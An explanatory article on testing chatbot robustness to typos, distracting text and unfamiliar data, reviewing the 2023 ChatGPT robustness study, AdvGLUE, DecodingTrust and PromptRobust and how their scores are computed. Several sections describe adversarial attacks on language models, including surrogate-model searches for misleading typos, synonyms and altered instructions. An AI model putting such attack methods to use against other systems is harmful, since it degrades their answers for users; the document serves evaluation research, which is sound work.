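# Typos, distractions and unfamiliar inputs: testing whether chatbots answer consistently

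## What it means for a chatbot to stay consistent, and how that is scored

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The best known, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. People who use chatbots misspell words, paste in irrelevant sentences, and write in styles that may be rare in the training text. The answer should stay the same despite these differences, a property researchers call robustness. They usually test it by asking a model a question in its original form and again in an altered form, then comparing the answers.

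The *clean input* is the question as originally written. A *perturbation* is a change to it that should leave the right answer the same, such as swapping two letters. A *distractor* is added text that has no bearing on the right answer. *Consistency* means giving the same answer across perturbations of a question, or across repeated runs of the identical question. A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it names Lyon as the capital of France under every spelling of the question.

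### What a typo does to the input

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which is used to look up the list of values that the network works on. Most common words are a single token, while rarer strings are split into several. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "doctor" whole but cuts the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". A person can see that two letters are swapped, but the model receives two unrelated numbers instead of one, and neither is the number for "doctor".

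Human readers barely notice typos. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) cites psychological work in which noisy text slowed reading by only 11% and readers often missed swapped letters.

It is less clear how much the changed token boundaries matter. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen small models that differ only in their tokenizers and gave them very easy questions, such as the capital of France. English typos reduced accuracy by an average of 15% relative to the clean questions. The drop was 17% for the model whose tokenizer splits everything into single bytes, even though a typo never moves a boundary there. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the days in a week also made six of the fourteen models answer incorrectly, although both words have their own tokens. Some of the damage evidently comes from the changed letters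 themselves.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) tests the effect of token boundaries alone by keeping the text the same but splitting it into single characters. Models with only their initial training produced no coherent output, while models further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, did much better. Tokens therefore explain why a typo changes the input more for a model than for a human reader, but they don't predict how many answers will change. That number can be small. In *LiteToken* (2026), misspellings such as "asssembly" lowered the question-answering accuracy of two open models, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B, by 1.78% and 0.98%.

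### Why the same question can get two answers

A chatbot's answer can also change when nothing in the question does. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the mechanism. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The standard conversion is

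p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. If "Yes" scores 2, "No" scores 1 and nothing else is in play, "Yes" has a 73% chance at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top token always wins. Each drawn token joins the input for the next step, so one different draw can send the rest of the answer somewhere else.

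A chatbot's answers can still vary when the temperature is set to zero, although that setting ought to remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to server traffic. Computers round when they add decimals, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one is chosen. *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a blog post on the company's experiment, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model, all of them the same for the first 102 tokens.

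Some models do not let the user set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that GPT-5 is one of them, so a tester has to accept the variation and measure it.

This *sampling noise* matters most for questions where a model gives substantial probability to more than one answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined the part that comes from hardware and batching and found almost no effect on tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

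### Random noise, attacks and unfamiliar data

Testers alter inputs under three conditions, and a score from one of them says little about the others.

*Random noise* is generated without using any model's answers. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), for example, a program draws the number of typos from a binomial distribution, picks tokens at random, and in each one doubles a letter or replaces it with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. The result estimates the average harm from typos of that kind at that rate.

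An *adversarial input* is one that someone has written or altered to make a model fail. The typo "oriignal" can be random noise or an attack, depending on how it was produced. If a tester tries fifty misspellings and keeps the one that fools a model, a 40% error rate on the resulting set does not mean that 40% of misspellings cause errors. The error rate also depends on which model the tester was trying to fool, since another model may fail on different inputs.

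An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different kind of data than the model's training data. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of judging hotel reviews with a model trained on appliance reviews. The paper also distinguishes OOD robustness mathematically from robustness to adversarial attacks. Adversarial robustness concerns the *largest* error over all changes to an input that stay below some size limit, while OOD robustness concerns the *average* error over other distributions of data.

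OOD tests also have two practical problems. A hotel review is not an altered version of an appliance review, so testers can't use scores that compare a question with its altered version and can only measure accuracy on the new data. Outsiders also seldom know what a commercial chatbot's training data contained, so they can rarely be sure that an input is OOD.

### One hundred questions, six scores

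Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first clean and then with typos.

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Researchers have drawn all of the following from tables like this one.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 80 − 78 | 2 points |
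| Relative accuracy drop | 2 / 80 | 2.5% |
| Flips | (10 + 8) / 100 | 18% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |
| Error on perturbed inputs | 22 / 100 | 22% |
| Right in both conditions | 70 / 100 | 70% |

The accuracy drop is the most common of these measures and the most forgiving, because the 8 gains cancel most of the 10 losses. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of model compression, points out that a model can change 3% of its answers and keep its accuracy if the gains offset the losses. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found the same pattern in recent chatbots in *The Illusion of Robustness*. When they put meaningless text in front of benchmark questions, gpt-5.5's accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points, while individual answers shifted in both directions. The drop may be the right measure for comparing two models across a million questions, but the flips are more useful to somebody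 with one question to ask.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions the model answers correctly when they are clean but gets wrong when they are perturbed. It leaves out the 8 questions that the model happened to get right only after perturbation. Error on perturbed inputs also counts the 12 questions that the model got wrong both times, so it mixes sensitivity to perturbation with lack of knowledge. A model that gets half of all questions wrong and never changes an answer has an error of 50% and an ASR of zero.

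Papers sometimes confuse attack success rate (ASR) with the plain error rate. Wang and colleagues define ASR as a share of the questions the model answered correctly in their clean form, but the figures they report as ASR fit the plain error rate. For example, their 39.9% for ChatGPT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, is 59 errors out of all 148 sentences.

The last score counts only questions the chatbot answers correctly in both conditions, which makes it the strictest of these scores. Family pass^4 is even stricter because it also requires correct answers on repeats and close variants of a question.

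None of the six scores shows whether the model changed its answer on the 12 questions it got wrong both times. On a four-option question, it may have picked B when the question was clean and C when it had a typo. Both answers are wrong, so the scores are the same as if it had picked B twice. The model's consistency is therefore between 70%, if all 12 answers changed, and 82%, if none did. If the model chose at random among the three wrong options each time, it would switch on about 8 of the 12, for a consistency of about 74%. Yes-or-no questions don't have this problem because they have only one wrong answer.

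Researchers disagree about whether to count changes from one wrong answer to another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), another study of compressed models, excludes them from its flips because freely worded answers rarely match exactly and users may care less about these changes. *Sirius-Tiamat* counts any change in the top option. This report uses the narrower definition of a flip. Reporting both measures takes almost no extra work on multiple-choice tests because, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) observes, the answer is a single letter, so it is trivial to check whether it is the same and whether it is right.

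### Asking the clean question twice

The 18 flips do not yet show that typos changed 18 answers, because a model unaffected by typos could produce almost the same table. Such a model might always get 61 of the 100 questions right, always get 3 wrong, and have an even chance of getting each of the other 36 right on any run. Over two runs, those 36 would be expected to split into 9 right both times, 9 wrong both times, 9 right only the first time and 9 right only the second. The expected table for all 100 questions is then 70, 9, 9 and 12, which is one question away from the table above. The typos would have an ASR of 9/79, or 11.4%, despite having no effect.

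If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the probability that one of two independent runs will be right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p). This is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and one half when p is one half. This random variation adds to the flips and the ASR whatever the perturbation does. On average it neither raises nor lowers the accuracy drop, but it makes small drops hard to trust, because eighteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 10 to 8 about four times in five.

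The remedy is to run the clean questions a second time and count the flips between the two clean runs. If there are 17, the typos had almost no detectable effect, but if there are 2, the typos caused most of the 18 flips. Without this control, researchers cannot tell the two cases apart, however many questions they use.

A model's results can change when it repeats the same task. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. Its overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but it produced the same number of valid test cases in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 requirements.

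Rerunning a question once gives a rough estimate of how much the answers change when no text is added. Zhang and colleagues asked each clean question 20 times to estimate this change, then subtracted it from their two summary scores, instability and worst-tail degradation.

### Where these tests come from

The main test designs are older than chatbots. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a sentence saying that a quarterback named Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a system that had correctly answered John Elway changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

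To make such sentences, a program changed the names and adjectives in the question, attached a false answer of the right type and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. One version of the attack tried every remaining sentence on the model and kept the most harmful, while another picked one at random. Without an added sentence, sixteen systems averaged 75.4 on F1, which measures word overlap between the given answer and the true one. They averaged 46.6 with a random sentence and 36.4 with the most harmful one. So adding a random sentence accounted for about 29 of the 39 points lost, and searching for the most harmful one accounted for the other 10.

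People lost 13.1 points under the searched version and 3.4 under the random one. Jia and Liang attributed much of the larger loss to chance, since taking the worst of up to five attempts gives a person up to five opportunities to make a mistake. A test without a clean rerun has the same problem. They also noticed that the systems failed because they were too stable, treating a statement about a different game as if it were about the one in the question, whereas typos cause failures when systems are too sensitive.

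Belinkov and Bisk applied to letters the kind of test that Jia and Liang had applied to sentences. They corrupted German text and measured translations into English with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation. One system fell from 34.2 to 3.4 when every word of four letters or more had two neighbouring letters swapped, and to 0.6 when every word had one wrong key. People don't type that badly, but with misspellings that real people had made, in up to about 40% of the words, the score was still only 10.7. Training on artificial typos did not protect the systems against the human ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later found that it could, provided the artificial typos included dropped and inserted letters. Results for one kind or rate of typo may therefore not hold for another.

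Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned the idea into a general tool, CheckList. Its *invariance test* alters an input in a way that should not matter and counts a failure whenever the prediction changes. The test does not require correct answers, so it can run on any unlabelled text. On tweets to airlines, swapping two letters changed the predictions of five sentiment classifiers (programs that label text as positive, negative or neutral) in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases. Adding a random web address or user name changed them in 7.4% to 24.8% of cases, and did so more often than the typo for all five classifiers.

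The test doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a classifier that labels everything "neutral" would get a perfect score. In a milder case from CheckList's results, RoBERTa had the lowest typo failure rate of the classifiers, at 3.8%, but mislabelled 81.8% of short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian."

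## The 2023 ChatGPT test: typos and distracting text chosen to mislead

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Wang and colleagues gave it 576 questions from an adversarial benchmark called AdvGLUE, 1,200 from another called ANLI, and 30 sentences to translate. ChatGPT made fewer errors than the nine models they compared it with on all six sets of questions, but it still got 18% to 55% of the questions wrong, depending on the set. The paper calls these percentages attack success rates, but they look like plain error rates, so readers can't tell from them how many of the errors the attacks caused.

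### Attacks found on older models

AdvGLUE contains altered versions of five language tasks from GLUE, which researchers used to rank models before chatbots. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In RTE, it decides whether one text follows from another. MNLI is the same except that it has three options: the second text follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

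In 2021, *Adversarial GLUE*, by a different team (Wang, Xu and colleagues), applied 14 attack methods to these tasks. Most of its *word-level* attacks find the words that most affect a model's answer and then try replacements. TextBugger replaces them with typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish", TextFooler with synonyms, and BERT-ATTACK with words that a language model predicts from the context.

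The team searched by attacking three stand-ins, called *surrogate models*: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models voting together. All are older systems that label text and can't hold a conversation. An altered sentence found on one surrogate was kept only if it also misled the other two and changed no more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining sentence, and at least four had to choose the original answer. Most of the machine-made attacks failed at least one of these checks.

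*Sentence-level* attacks either rephrase the sentence or add a distractor. One distractor is the phrase "and true is true", repeated five times. Another is a random web link or user name, taken from the CheckList tool by Ribeiro and colleagues. The team considered distractors harmless by definition and did not filter them.

The *human-written* items come from earlier tests. Some use templates to check whether a model understands negation, numbers or the order of events, and others reuse Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. These items have no clean original in GLUE, so a wrong answer may only mean that the question is hard.

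The typos in AdvGLUE had already misled three other models, but nobody searched for typos that mislead ChatGPT in particular. ChatGPT's error rate on AdvGLUE is therefore neither its rate on everyday typos nor its worst case. Among older models, such attacks often worked on models that hadn't been used to choose them. ELECTRA was not one of the three, but its average score fell from 93.2 on GLUE to 41.7 on AdvGLUE.

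### "Hog Kong" and a web link

Wang and colleagues print eight AdvGLUE items with ChatGPT's answers. One item pairs the questions "What are the best things in Hog Kong?" and "What is the best thing in Hong Kong?" The right answer is "equivalent", but ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, both answered "not equivalent". The typo may have caused ChatGPT's error, but the questions also differ in that one asks for several things and the other for a single thing. ChatGPT might have given the same answer with Hong Kong spelled correctly, but the paper does not report its answer to that version.

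In another item, a random web link follows the film-review sentence "holden caulfield did it better". ChatGPT correctly called the sentence negative, while text-davinci-003 called it positive. The same happened with the other printed review with a link.

The third example contains a random user name. The question asks for the minimum requirement to teach in Canada, and the sentence says that most provinces require a second bachelor's degree, such as a Bachelor of Education. Both models classified the sentence as answering the question. The benchmark counts that as an error, though many readers would agree with the models. Because user names are distractors, this item did not go through AdvGLUE's human check.

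### Why ANLI is a different kind of test

ANLI uses newly written statements instead of altering existing questions. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, showed paid workers a short passage and one of three labels, such as "definitely correct". Each worker tried to write a statement that fit the label but that a model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other people then checked the label of every statement that had misled the model.

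One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered that the passage neither implied nor contradicted it. The statement contains no typo or distracting text, and there is no clean version to compare it with.

The team ran three rounds of this process, training a stronger model between rounds. Wang and colleagues used the test questions from the third round, which adds news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides to the Wikipedia passages. In that round the model made confirmed errors on only 8.6% of the workers' statements, and the test set consists entirely of such errors. An error rate on ANLI is therefore a poor guide to how often a model misjudges statements that people write for other reasons.

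ChatGPT got 55.3% of these questions wrong, an accuracy of 44.7%. A RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on all three rounds scored 44.4%. ChatGPT matched it with no known training on the task. That is a respectable result for a general chatbot, but it doesn't measure robustness to changed wording.

### One-word answers from a website

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT (and NLP Foundation Models)*, a set of slides about the study, Wang (2023) explains that the team put the questions to ChatGPT through its website because it had no programming interface yet. All the answers come from the 13 February version. The test was *zero-shot*, meaning the models received an instruction but no worked examples or extra training. For film reviews, the instruction was to classify the sentence as "positive" or "negative" and reply with "just one word". The researchers processed some answers by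 hand because the models did not always follow the format.

Some of the instructions were unclear. For QNLI, the paper's wording gives the labels "entailment or not_entailment" for a question and a sentence, without explaining that the task is to decide whether the sentence answers the question. For several tasks, the wording in the slides differs from that in the paper, which makes the test harder to repeat.

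The table gives the published percentages for the two strongest models and the number of errors each percentage corresponds to. The margin is the usual 95% margin of error for ChatGPT's percentage, in percentage points.

| Set | Questions | ChatGPT wrong | Margin | text-davinci-003 wrong | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 39.9% (59) | ± 7.9 | 44.6% (66) | 50.0% |
| QQP | 78 | 18.0% (14) | ± 8.5 | 55.1% (43) | 50.0% |
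| MNLI | 121 | 32.2% (39) | ± 8.3 | 44.6% (54) | 66.7% |
| QNLI | 148 | 34.5% (51) | ± 7.7 | 38.5% (57) | 50.0% |
| RTE | 81 | 24.7% (20) | ± 9.4 | 34.6% (28) | 50.0% |
| ANLI | 1,200 | 55.3% (664) | ± 2.8 | 62.9% (755) | 66.7% |

For the translation test, the team picked 30 AdvGLUE sentences at random and wrote Chinese translations to compare with the models' output. ChatGPT scored 26.3 on BLEU, behind text-davinci-003 at 30.6 but ahead of two dedicated translation models at 18.1 and 15.2. The researchers found ChatGPT's translations readable despite the attacks. This is not very surprising, since the attacks were designed to change a label such as "positive", not to spoil a translation. The team did not translate the clean sentences for comparison.

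### What the percentages measure

The paper prints this formula for the attack success rate:

ASR = Σ ( 1[f(A(x)) ≠ y] / 1[f(x) = y] )

Here x is a clean question, A(x) is the same question after the attack, f gives the model's answer and y is the right answer. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Whenever the model gets the clean question wrong, the formula divides by zero. For the remaining questions it adds up ones and zeros, which produces a count and not a rate. Wang and colleagues took the formula from *Adversarial GLUE*, which has the same mistake. A working version counts the questions first and divides once:

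ASR = Σ 1[f(x) = y and f(A(x)) ≠ y] / Σ 1[f(x) = y]

This calculation requires the model's answers to the clean questions, which the paper doesn't report. The published scores also fit a simpler calculation. Allowing for rounding, 49 of the paper's 50 AdvGLUE scores equal a whole number of errors divided by the total number of questions. This would be extremely unlikely if the researchers had divided by the number of clean questions each model answered correctly. With 148 questions, only about one in seven percentages with one decimal place matches a whole number of errors.

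Another clue is that two of the weaker models, GPT-J-6B and BLOOM, have identical scores on all six sets, probably because each gave the same answer to nearly every question in a set. If a model labels every film-review sentence positive whether or not it has been attacked, its true ASR on that set would be zero, but the paper reports 48.7% for both models.

Microsoft's page for the study's code also calls the metric ASR but does not explain how it is calculated. It says running the code will not reproduce the final results because some answers need processing by hand. The arithmetic is strong evidence that the figures are plain error rates, but the page does not confirm how the team computed them.

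*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) points out that accuracy under attack can rise while a model becomes less robust. Suppose an old model answers 60 of 100 clean questions correctly, and an attack makes it get 10% of those wrong, leaving 54. A new model answers 80 correctly, and the same attack makes it get 20% of those wrong, leaving 64. The new model makes fewer errors under attack, even though the attack succeeds twice as often. ChatGPT's lead over the older models could come from better resistance to the attacks, being better at the tasks overall, or both.

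Testing on the clean originals would have taken some extra work in February 2023, because AdvGLUE's website did not offer a development set containing them until 20 March, about a month after the study.

### How much the small sets can show

Several of ChatGPT's leads are too small to rely on. On QNLI, it made 51 errors and text-davinci-003 made 57. That is a difference of 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Because both models answered the same questions, counting the questions that only one of them got right would allow a more precise comparison, but the paper doesn't report that count. If there were 30 such questions, they would have split 18 to 12, and 30 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. ChatGPT's leads on SST-2 and RTE are also within the margin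 of error.

Across the five AdvGLUE sets, ChatGPT made 183 errors and text-davinci-003 made 248. But 29 of the 65 extra errors came from QQP, where text-davinci-003 did worse than guessing and far worse than its predecessor, text-davinci-002, which got 28.2% wrong. A misunderstanding of the instruction might explain that result better than typos do. Without QQP, ChatGPT still made fewer errors, 169 to 205 on 498 questions.

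The researchers acknowledged many of these limits. They called the study preliminary, attributed the small sets partly to the lack of a programming interface, and said that better instructions could improve the scores. They also noted that ChatGPT is a chatbot, not a text classifier, and that their results "have nothing to do with" its robustness in online chat. The results probably do have some bearing on chat, since typos and stray links turn up there too, though people rarely ask a chatbot for a one-word label.

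### The clean scores, a few months later

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), who included several of AdvGLUE's makers, supplied the missing comparison in *DecodingTrust*. They tested the 1 March version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and the 14 March version of GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's larger test set and on corresponding clean questions from GLUE. The table shows error rates calculated from the accuracies they reported.

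| Task | GPT-3.5, clean | GPT-3.5, AdvGLUE | GPT-4, clean | GPT-4, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 15.8% | 37.4% | 12.6% | 30.1% |
| QQP | 14.6% | 18.0% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| MNLI, matched genres | 31.9% | 42.3% | 17.0% | 30.0% |
| MNLI, other genres | 27.2% | 47.0% | 18.9% | 32.0% |
| QNLI | 21.7% | 33.0% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| RTE | 14.2% | 18.1% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Average | 20.9% | 32.6% | 12.4% | 21.8% |

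The GPT-3.5 error rates on AdvGLUE are close to the February figures for SST-2, QQP and QNLI, so the clean column is a reasonable guide to the baseline the earlier study lacked. On QQP, GPT-3.5 got 14.6% of the clean questions wrong and 18.0% of the altered ones. If the February version was similar, it would have made about 11 of its 14 errors without any attack. On SST-2, it would have made about 23 of its 59 errors anyway, so the altered text would still have had a large effect. These figures are rough because the questions, instructions and model version all differ. Some of the gap on MNLI may also come from human-written items, which are harder and have no clean counterpart.

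*DecodingTrust* also breaks the results down by attack. It calls these figures attack success rates, but they too appear to be error rates, because elsewhere the paper treats attack success rate as one minus accuracy. With TextBugger's typos, GPT-4 made errors in 9.4% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 19.5%. Neither figure is higher than the model's average error rate on clean questions, so typos chosen to mislead BERT and RoBERTa did little visible harm to either model. Error rates were much higher on items with random links and user names, at 33.3% for GPT-4 and 42.4% for GPT-3.5. On the 57 items based on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, GPT-3.5 made 6 errors and GPT-4 made none. GPT-4 got 71 of the 193 items from ANLI wrong.

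Warning the models did not help. One version of the instructions said that an adversary might have added typos, grammar errors or synonyms, and told the model to ignore them. GPT-4's average accuracy on AdvGLUE was 78.4% with this warning and 78.2% with the basic instructions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.1%, and the model gave more answers that were not among the options.

### Newer surrogates and a harder test

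GPT-4 did well on AdvGLUE, but this did not show whether it resisted attacks in general or only those found on older models. *DecodingTrust* therefore searched for new word-level attacks on three open chatbots from 2023: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. It then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting set, AdvGLUE++, so these attacks had also been found on models other than those tested.

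The attacks found on Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna were still much more effective than those in AdvGLUE. GPT-4's average accuracy was 78.2% on AdvGLUE, but 55.6% on the attacks from Alpaca, 59.0% on those from Vicuna and 63.3% on those from StableVicuna. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67.4% to between 49.2% and 59.7%. Alpaca's makers trained it on instruction data they collected from GPT-3.5, which may help explain why the attacks found on Alpaca carried over best.

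The largest fall was on QQP, where GPT-4 went from 92.2% on AdvGLUE to 23.1% on the Alpaca attacks. GPT-3.5 scored 24.6% on the same attacks, and guessing would give about 50%. Both models may share a serious weakness, but some of the questions may also be faulty. Replacing a word in one of two equivalent questions can change its meaning, so that the benchmark marks the correct answer, "not equivalent", as wrong. A search that keeps whatever changes a model's answer tends to collect such cases. Five people checked each machine-altered sentence in AdvGLUE. *DecodingTrust* mentions no such check for AdvGLUE++ in its main text, so the low accuracies on AdvGLUE++ may overstate how easily the two models fail.

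### Attacking the instruction

Every attack so far changes the text that a model has to judge. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which shares some authors with the ChatGPT study, changes the instruction and leaves that text alone. One bad instruction can do more damage than one bad question, because a developer may write it once and use it for thousands of questions. The benchmark was first called PromptBench, a name that *PromptBench* (2023) reuses for a software library with the same seven attacks.

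The attacks add typos to the instruction, replace its words, add irrelevant text at the end, or imitate the phrasing of speakers of other languages. For the last kind, the team wrote instructions in six languages and translated them into English. The team produced 4,788 altered instructions in all and tested them on 13 datasets. Unlike the February study, it also ran every clean instruction and reported the relative drop in score, so a fall from 80% to 60% accuracy counts as a 25% loss.

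Averaged over models and datasets, replacing words lowered performance by 31% to 33%, typos by 17% to 21%, and added text by 11% to 12%. ChatGPT's performance fell by 18% on average and Vicuna's by 69%. The losses varied so much from one instruction to another that the standard deviation for ChatGPT, 26 points, was larger than its average loss. Adding three worked examples to an instruction reduced the average loss from about 33% to 21%.

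The order of the attacks is nearly the reverse of the one in *DecodingTrust*, where error rates were higher with added text than with changed words. One likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues searched for harmful words on each model they tested, except GPT-4. Typos and synonyms tuned to one model may be much less effective on another, whereas a random string isn't tuned to any model. The two studies also altered different parts of the input, so the comparison can't prove this explanation.

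The transfer results in *PromptRobust* are consistent with this. When Zhu and colleagues gave T5-large and UL2 the most damaging BERT-ATTACK instructions found on ChatGPT, the average losses were only 5% and 8%. GPT-4 also lost 8% overall, but searching on it directly was too expensive, so the team tested it only with instructions found on ChatGPT. They warn that this may be why it appeared robust.

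The researchers say the altered instructions simulate mistakes that users might make, and at least 85% of people in their survey found them acceptable. But the instructions may not be typical, because producing each one took about 100 passes through a dataset on average, in search of wording that would lower the score. A person who mistypes an instruction makes one attempt and isn't trying to lower the score, so the average loss from ordinary typos is probably well below 17%.

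### AdvGLUE since 2023

AdvGLUE's makers released the full test set in January 2024, with its answers and the clean originals. Anyone can now compare a model's scores on the altered and original questions, something that was missing in February 2023. But newer models may have seen the released questions in training, so a high score could reflect memory as well as robustness.

Evaluation services have adopted the benchmark but do not always make the comparison. According to its *SST2* and *MNLI* test descriptions, aiXamine sends a model the altered sentences and parses its answers, and the MNLI score is the fraction of labels the model gets right. This score has the same weakness as the 2023 figures.

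AdvGLUE is also entirely in English. *ChatGPT in Threefold* found that ChatGPT resisted adversarial texts in English but was vulnerable to those in Chinese.

AdvGLUE is a less useful guide to the models of 2026 than tests that compare clean and altered questions directly. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on gpt-5.5, but they only added text, so their result does not show how gpt-5.5 would handle typos chosen to mislead it.

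## The 2023 ChatGPT test: product reviews and medical dialogues as unfamiliar data

Wang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on 331 customer reviews from the Indian shopping site Flipkart and 100 medical dialogues from a dataset called DDXPlus, hoping that both would be unfamiliar to it. ChatGPT scored 60.6 on the reviews, matching a model with only 435 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and 20.2 on the dialogues. It is hard to tell how much unfamiliarity affected either score because OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training data.

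### Reviews chosen by length, patients made by computer

The Flipkart dataset contains 205,053 reviews of 104 types of product, each labelled positive, neutral or negative. To keep the experiment manageable, the researchers used only reviews between 150 and 160 characters long. Reviews of that length, about two lines of text, can mix praise with complaint, and four of the five printed in the paper do. The models had to answer with one of the three labels.

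*DDXPlus* (2022) presents a dataset of about 1.3 million synthetic (computer-generated) patients for building systems that question a patient, collect symptoms and suggest diseases for a doctor to review. Wang and colleagues drew 100 records at random and translated them from French with the dataset's own dictionaries. Each record became a short text with the patient's age, sex and first complaint, followed by a doctor's questions and the patient's answers.

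The researchers asked the model to imagine being an intern doctor and to choose one of 49 diseases or "cannot decide". They also asked for a single word, although many of the options, such as "acute pulmonary edema", are longer. Every patient in the dataset has a disease, so "cannot decide" is always wrong. This penalises caution, and the researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to offer suggestions and recommend further tests instead of giving a firm diagnosis.

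### What an F1 of 60 means

The study scores both sets with F1, which combines *precision* and *recall*. For the label "negative", precision is the share of the model's "negative" answers that are right, and recall is the share of negative reviews that the model labels "negative".

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 60 reviews are negative and a model labels 40 reviews negative, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 60%.

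With several labels, researchers often calculate F1 for each and take the plain average, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. If there are three labels and 80 of 100 reviews are positive, a model that calls every review positive has an accuracy of 80% but an average F1 of only about 30%. The paper does not state its averaging method, so readers cannot convert ChatGPT's 60.6 into a number of correct answers.

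| Model | Flipkart F1 | DDXPlus F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| DeBERTa-L | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| BART-L | 57.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-J-6B | 28.0 | 2.4 |
| Flan-T5-L | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-NEOX-20B | 39.4 | 12.3 |
| OPT-66B | 44.5 | 0.3 |
| BLOOM | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.3 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT | 60.6 | 20.2 |

Six of the ten models scored within 3.3 points of one another on Flipkart. DeBERTa-L also had an advantage because it can only choose among the labels offered, while a model that writes text can give an answer that isn't one of them.

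Wang and colleagues concluded from DDXPlus that ChatGPT understands dialogue better than other models. The results do show that ChatGPT and the two text-davinci models did better than the rest, but ChatGPT's lead of 0.6 points over text-davinci-003 is too small to show a difference between those two. With 100 patients and 49 diseases, each disease comes up about twice, so if the score is a plain average over diseases, one more correct diagnosis can add one or two points.

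### Reviews with doubtful labels

The paper prints five Flipkart reviews, and ChatGPT's answer matched the label on only one. One of the others begins "worst product dont buy" and describes smoke coming out of the device, but its label is positive. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both answered "negative", and the study counted both as wrong. Another review says an inverter arrived in a messy box but works fine, with "no issue". Its label is negative, and both models called it positive.

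The researchers say it is hard to analyse why ChatGPT fails on out-of-distribution data because a distribution is hard to quantify. For these two reviews, a simpler explanation is that the labels are wrong. Five hand-picked examples can't show how common wrong labels are, but even a modest share would limit the score any model could reach, and would help explain why such different models have similar scores just below 61.

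### Release date as a stand-in for training data

Wang and colleagues knew only that ChatGPT's training data reportedly extended to 2021, so they chose datasets released in 2022. They ruled out older benchmarks, including GLUE, because ChatGPT might have been trained on them.

The researchers argued that data distributions shift over time as well as between subjects. ChatGPT may have been trained on many product reviews, but not on these, and later reviews may differ from earlier ones. They suggested thinking of the two sets as "out-of-example" data.

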